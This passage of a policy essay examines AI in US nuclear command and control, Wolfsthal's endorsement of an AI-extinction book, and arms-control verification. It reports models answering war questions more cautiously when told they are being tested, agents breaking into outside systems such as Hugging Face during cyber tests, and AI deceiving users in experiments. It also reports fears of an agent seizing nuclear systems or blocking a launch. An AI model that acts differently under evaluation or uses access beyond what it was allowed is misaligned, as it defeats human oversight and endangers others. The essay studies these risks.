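The inconsistency of the answers is more informative. When the researchers asked a model the same crisis question five times, all five answers matched only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use on some runs and a non-nuclear option on others. A president who asked once would see only one answer and have no way of knowing how the others differed. The study had no human comparison group, and a panel of generals might also have disagreed, but the president would have heard their disagreement.

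Models may answer differently when they are told they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding one sentence that said they were being tested for alignment with human values cut the average answer from 20.7 to 7.3. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models without that sentence, but with it, civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12. A reassuring result in a safety test is therefore weak evidence of how a model would advise a real commander.

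Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter of the Council on Foreign Relations conclude that calls to restrict off-the-shelf large language models in national security are premature. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), they reran a simplified version of Schneider's game with a short added instruction to consider de-escalation. The average escalation score fell by 57% and nuclear actions disappeared. Making the model's output less random also cut the score by up to 48%.

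They tested only one small model and did not measure whether the calmer countries still achieved their aims. If fewer than fifty words can halve a model's escalation score, other words could presumably raise it. Whoever writes the instructions therefore gains influence over advice that the president may take for neutral analysis. This supports Wolfsthal's concern about design choices, although the result also shows that good design can help.

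### The case for wider use

Military officers who want more AI in NC3 mostly want it for supporting tasks. Wolfsthal and Stephenson note that General Cotton saw potential value in AI for secure communications. At a 2025 symposium covered in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, Air Force and Space Force officers said AI could route orders quickly and securely, process intelligence, help with maintenance and speed up decisions, while people would still decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

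Wolfsthal would probably accept much of this list. His views on maintenance are easy to reconcile with the officers', and there is a good argument for using AI to keep a damaged network working. The main disagreement is about speed. Faster analysis could give a president more time to think, but workshop participants warned that it could also encourage leaders to decide sooner. A panellist at the 2026 roundtable added that delay can calm a crisis because it gives diplomats time to talk.

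Several experts besides Shanahan take positions between the enthusiasts and the sceptics. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Herbert Lin, a Stanford specialist in technology and security, sees opportunities for AI in planning and maintenance, provided that avoiding catastrophe and preserving human judgement come first. Mallory Stewart, a former assistant secretary of state for arms control, said in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* that cutting AI off entirely would also be a problem, and that governments should keep reassessing its risks.

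These positions are close to Wolfsthal's, but they do not settle where the limits should be. Lin counts planning among the opportunities, while the workshop participants considered it a higher-risk use. Both views can be right. Planners have months to check a model's work in peacetime, but a mistake they miss may appear years later in an option presented to the president, when there is no time to check it again.

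### Buying time and writing rules

The Federation of American Scientists published five recommendations from the 2025 workshop. It said the bodies that run NC3 should write explicit guidelines and metrics for judging AI proposals. They should also turn human control into technical requirements, training and doctrine, and keep AI out of the most sensitive components, such as launch authority. Before adopting AI, they should compare it with other ways to get the same benefit. The Federation also recommended opening talks with other nuclear powers, starting with shared terms and confidence-building measures, and training people to think critically about AI under stress.

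The comparison is the most useful of these, especially for decision time. If AI cut three minutes from the assessment of an attack, a president with eight minutes to decide would have eleven. A policy of not launching on warning could give the president hours or days, without depending on a new model working correctly. Some officials would still prefer the three minutes because the policy would put the land-based missiles at risk, but they would have to defend that choice openly instead of treating AI as the only way to gain time.

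In September 2025 Wolfsthal told Politico, in a remark reported by Futurism, that the Pentagon had "no standing guidance, as far as we can tell" on whether and how to integrate AI into NC3. Such guidance would be more specific than the promises of human control. A programme manager cannot use a rule that a person must approve a launch to decide whether to buy software that labels satellite images.

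His statement probably still held in March 2026. That month, the Federation of American Scientists was still asking for explicit limits on AI in nuclear decisions and for a dedicated system to test it, while the Pentagon, through its "AI-first" strategy of January 2026, was pressing the armed forces to adopt AI faster. The evidence since then is thinner. Kimball complained in September 2026 that human control had no agreed definitions, which suggests that the gap remained, but he was writing about governments in general, and the Pentagon may have guidance that is classified.

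## Superintelligence, the Doomsday Clock and lessons from arms control

Wolfsthal's strongest statement about AI, which has little to do with nuclear command, is his endorsement of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with anything like today's methods, everyone on Earth will die. Developers adjust billions of numbers until such a system performs well, rather than writing its goals, so it may end up with drives that they never intended and that their tests do not reveal. If it were far more capable than people, it would pursue those drives successfully, and people would die because they were in the way or because it had another use for the resources they need. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide treaty to stop this work. An international body would monitor AI chips, perhaps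 starting with anyone who owns more than eight of the best chips of 2024, and governments would ban publishing research on more efficient methods. If a country refused and built a forbidden data centre, the others would destroy it, even if that country threatened to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

### What Wolfsthal signed

The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* carries two versions of Wolfsthal's endorsement. In the short version, on the main praise page, he calls the book "a compelling case" that superhuman AI would "almost certainly" lead to human annihilation, and says governments must take "collective and effective action". In the longer version, on the full list of praise, he adds that policy discussion of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is "dangerously low" and predicts that companies' incentives to build superintelligence will prevail unless governments act together.

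The longer version is less precise about what would kill everyone, because Wolfsthal starts with AGI and ends with superintelligence as though they were the same. AGI usually means AI that can do most mental work about as well as people can, and an AI at that level might not be able to overpower humanity. In both versions he also omits the book's qualification about today's methods, which makes his wording stronger in that respect than the claim he is endorsing.

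Still, he commits himself only to what would happen if someone built such an AI. The overall risk also depends on whether anyone does:

P(extinction from superhuman AI) = P(someone builds it) × P(extinction, if someone builds it).

Someone who put the first probability at 10% and the second at 95% would put the overall risk at 9.5%. Wolfsthal estimates neither probability and gives no date. He also does not endorse a particular treaty, since "collective and effective action" could mean shared safety tests or a worldwide ban. The endorsement does not show that he supports bombing data centres in the face of a nuclear threat, and his career trying to prevent nuclear war makes that unlikely. Its clearest policy view is that companies will not stop by themselves, which people who think extinction is unlikely could also accept.

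Other endorsers were more guarded. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, recommended the book as a compelling account of risks that highly advanced AI "could pose". Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, said readers did not have to agree with the book's prediction or prescriptions to find it thought-provoking. Shanahan doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction, though he conceded that he might lack imagination, and he thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration. Wolfsthal, by contrast, praised the case for the prediction and did not mention the proposals.

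Publishers print only favourable endorsements, so the book's list of praise cannot show what share of national security specialists agree with Wolfsthal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, circulated advance copies. According to MIRI's *New Endorsements for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, many people in Congress and the executive branch declined to comment publicly.

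The endorsement is much better evidence of what Wolfsthal himself thinks. He endorsed an unusually strong claim when milder wording was available, and MIRI reports that he also shared the book's announcement enthusiastically on LinkedIn. MIRI, which is not a neutral source, also says that some of the officials who stayed silent had praised the book in private, so their silence did not always mean disagreement. The Future of Life Institute, which paid for Wolfsthal's AI workshop, was co-founded by another endorser, the physicist Max Tegmark. That connection may have brought the book's argument to Wolfsthal's attention, but it is no reason to doubt that he meant what he wrote.

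### Rogue AI and agents

Wolfsthal sounded much calmer a few weeks before the book came out. Gault (2025) reported in Wired, in *Nuclear Experts Say Mixing AI and Nuclear Weapons Is Inevitable*, that he worried less about a rogue AI starting a nuclear war than about people automating parts of nuclear command. He had not changed his mind between the article and the book's release, because MIRI had already published his endorsement in June.

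Both statements can be true. Gault was writing about AI in nuclear forces, while Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not need to involve nuclear weapons at all. A superhuman AI might kill people with an engineered disease, for example. Wolfsthal may also think that superhuman AI is far off and worry first about software that the Pentagon could buy next year.

But the fit is not perfect. Several companies are openly trying to build superhuman AI, and someone convinced that success would almost certainly kill everyone would normally worry about that. Perhaps Wolfsthal expects the companies to fail or to take decades, or perhaps he agrees with the book less fully than his endorsement suggests. Most likely, he was just answering a question about nuclear war.

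In the last paragraph of his solo paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Wolfsthal turned from particular uses of AI to whether people can control AI agents at all. He called the agents of 2025 "rudimentary", but thought it possible to imagine powerful ones acting outside their design with disastrous results. He noted that AI systems had already deceived users in controlled experiments and warned that such risks "may be closer than they appear".

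In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack. That September, Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during tests, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Agents acting outside their design are therefore no longer hypothetical, although none of these incidents involved superhuman AI or nuclear weapons.

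Some participants in the 2025 workshop worried about agents taking over nuclear systems. They discussed "air gapping", or physically separating a computer from other networks so that an agent cannot spread. Somebody also raised the possibility of an agent taking over and preventing a launch. That would break the "always" half of the always/never standard, and a government that feared it might keep more weapons ready to fire.

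### AI and the Doomsday Clock

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, whose board includes Wolfsthal, has taken a more conventional position than he did in his endorsement, treating AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse. In January 2025 the board moved the Doomsday Clock from 90 to 89 seconds to midnight. *Doomsday Clock set at 89 seconds to midnight* (Dombovari, 2025) quotes board member Herbert Lin asking whether and how AI should support nuclear decisions, even when a person always makes the final choice. Lin also raised the problem of weapons that pick and destroy targets without human intervention and warned that AI could make it harder for societies to agree on facts.

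In 2026 the board moved the Clock to 85 seconds to midnight. In the accompanying statement, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists warned that the United States, Russia and China were all bringing AI into their defence sectors, and that AI might help someone design a pathogen against which people have no effective defence. It criticised the Trump administration for revoking an executive order on AI safety, and asked the three powers to discuss guidelines for military AI, particularly in nuclear command.

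In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies*, the board described logistics and planning as relatively benign uses of military AI and thought command and control might be more problematic. It also warned that relying too heavily on "black-box" systems, whose workings people cannot inspect, could be seriously dangerous even with a human in the loop. This is close to Wolfsthal's view of nuclear command. But the board did not mention superhuman AI there or in the main statement, so neither text supports attributing the claim in his endorsement to the Bulletin.

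AI was one of several reasons the Bulletin's board gave for moving the Clock four seconds, to 85 seconds to midnight. The board also cited the arms race, three conflicts involving nuclear powers, climate change, biological threats and the rise of autocracy. Singer therefore overstates AI's role when he writes in AI Frontiers that fear of AI in nuclear decisions had become so great that the Bulletin moved the Clock. The seconds are symbolic, so no one can work out how many of them are due to AI.

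Wolfsthal addressed only nuclear weapons in the 2026 announcement. In the Bulletin's press release (Starkey, 2026), he says it was "almost impossible to identify a nuclear issue that got better" in 2025 and calls for binding limits on arsenals, better crisis communication and an end to nuclear threats. Another board member, Steve Fetter, spoke about AI, arguing that technological competition was making it harder for countries to cooperate on the risks.

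Harris interviewed Wolfsthal for a radio programme soon afterwards (*Looming Threat of Nuclear Weapons, AI and Climate Crisis Move Doomsday Clock*). In the published transcript, Wolfsthal mentioned AI once, as one of several disruptive technologies along with disinformation and bioengineering, and then discussed New START. The board seems to have divided the subjects among its members, so the single mention is weak evidence that he had become less worried about AI. It does suggest the endorsement had not changed what he chose to talk about.

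In October 2026 the Bulletin also published *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026), which argues that today's AI could contribute to nuclear war without launching a weapon, recommending a strike or intending any harm. Paul Slovic is a psychologist who studies how people judge risk. He and Lin worry about AI's effect on leaders who are already bad at grasping mass death. They call this weakness "psychic numbing", meaning that people's feelings do not keep up with the number of victims.

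In a survey experiment, nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war against Iran in which a nuclear strike on a major city would end the war sooner and prevent further American troop deaths. Among respondents told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% supported it. Support was only four percentage points lower, at 27.6%, among those told it would kill 2 million.

The researchers then showed respondents both strikes together. Support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1%, but the share who supported one of the two strikes rose to 40%. The smaller strike looked moderate by comparison, although it would have killed 100,000 people.

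The experiment did not involve AI, and its respondents were ordinary citizens answering a survey, so it cannot show how much AI would change a president's decision. But because the respondents had clear casualty figures, their choices are good evidence for Slovic and Lin's claim that making AI more accurate would not solve the whole problem. The experiment also adds to Wolfsthal's concern about how software presents information. An AI that helped draft strike options could make one more attractive by placing a worse one beside it, without presenting any false information. Slovic and Lin want institutional guardrails that protect leaders from their worst impulses. These guardrails would be useful whether or not anyone builds superhuman AI.

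### What arms control offers

Wolfsthal's case for arms control does not depend on trust between the parties. He told Harris that Washington and Moscow had agreed on limits while pointing nuclear weapons at each other and fighting proxy wars, because both thought an unlimited race was dangerous. Without limits, each side suspects that it is falling behind and builds more, which gives the other a reason to do the same. This reasoning could also apply to companies and countries racing to build AI, and his remark about company incentives suggests something similar, but he did not make the comparison in the interview.

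His two papers for the Federation of American Scientists contain more direct lessons, though they concern AI in nuclear command and do not discuss a treaty on superhuman AI. He mainly suggests seeking agreement on specific uses of AI. He and Stephenson also point out that past arms control covered warheads and the missiles and aircraft that deliver them, but not the digital systems behind them. They think this gap is becoming more serious as the United States connects nuclear command more closely to conventional command, because an attack on one could then look like an attack on the other. They leave the question of verification open, and they ask the workshop whether international agreements are possible or desirable.

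The Federation of American Scientists compared AI with nuclear weapons more fully at its roundtable on 10 February 2026. Its summary, published after Wolfsthal had left, reports what more than 60 participants said, not his own views. Participants doubted that an organisation like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would suit AI. The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear programmes to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. Governments built the first nuclear weapons and kept control of them, whereas private companies lead AI development and sell it widely. The risks of AI are also less certain than those of a nuclear explosion, and many more people could misuse it.

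Some people propose to control compute, or computing power, in the way that the IAEA monitors uranium and plutonium. Ankit Panda, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, explained the technical difficulty in a paper for the roundtable: "fissile material is not compute". Physics makes the IAEA's job easier, because very few materials can fuel a bomb and inspectors can estimate in advance how much a country would need. The agency's figure for plutonium is eight kilograms. Nobody can calculate a similar figure for the compute needed to build dangerous AI, because the result also depends on data, training methods and system design.

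Panda also doubts that the world would notice a breakthrough at once. American aircraft detected radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, and even then analysts disagreed about what had happened. A company or government that built superhuman AI might leave no such trace. He sees a political lesson in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. A similar bargain over AI would need to offer something to countries without the technology, which Panda expects to be hard to arrange.

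The Federation concluded that governments and companies should start with small agreements, such as red lines around the most dangerous uses, shared testing practices and common terms, and build on them over time. This is close to Wolfsthal's approach to nuclear command but harder to reconcile with his endorsement, because norms that take decades to develop would be of little use if somebody built superhuman AI in five years.

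*Converging Risks* (2026), a later report from the Federation of American Scientists, describes three contested views of AI's future. One is that AI is overhyped, another is that it is a powerful but manageable technology, and the third includes loss of control over superhuman AI. The Federation advises policymakers to ask what evidence would support or challenge a predicted risk, and whether that evidence would arrive in time to change course. This is a sensible test, but Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the decisive evidence will come too late, when the AI is already out of control. The weight their answer deserves depends largely on probabilities and dates, which Wolfsthal left out.

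### Counting missiles and checking computers

New START shows what made nuclear limits verifiable. The United States and Russia could each deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads. Each regularly gave the other a list of its missiles, with the location and identifying number of each one. Inspectors could visit bases with deployed weapons up to ten times a year. An American team would arrive at short notice and choose a missile, and the Russian crew would open the missile's nose. Covers hid the warheads' design, but the Americans could count the warheads and check the number against Russia's declaration.

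Suppose Russia had 100 missiles and had secretly added one warhead to ten of them. If inspectors checked ten different missiles at random, the chance of finding at least one violation would be

1 − (90/100 × 89/99 × … × 81/91) ≈ 67%.

Russia would face a two-in-three chance of exposure each year to gain ten warheads, which would hardly affect the balance between the two countries. Even this system needed political support. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

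If the two countries agreed to keep AI out of launch decisions, an inspector visiting a command bunker could not tell what software the computers were running by looking at them. A computer that predicts maintenance problems during the visit could run a forbidden program the next day, and the crew could delete or copy that program in minutes. Reading the code would help, but neither country would let a rival study the software that controls its nuclear weapons, because the rival might learn how to attack it. Inspectors can count warheads under covers that hide their design, but there is no simple equivalent for software.

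Computing power is easier to inspect. AI chips are physical objects, only a few companies can make the best ones, and a large data centre uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips much as they counted warheads. But they could not learn from the count what the chips were doing, and the same number of chips could support more capable AI as methods improved. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, then after five years a fixed limit would allow an AI that would have needed 32 times as much computing power at the start.

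Yudkowsky and Soares deal with this by setting the limit very low and restricting research on efficiency. That is a reasonable answer to Panda's point that nobody knows where the danger begins, because a limit can be safe without being precise. But such a low limit would put much harmless computing under international control, and inspectors would have to monitor companies around the world instead of a few dozen military bases.

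The two kinds of agreement also differ in how much an undetected violation would matter. Ten hidden warheads would leave both countries able to retaliate. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, one hidden project could kill everyone, and a 67% chance of catching it would be far too low. A ban on AI launch authority can work with weaker verification, because few governments seem to want to break it.
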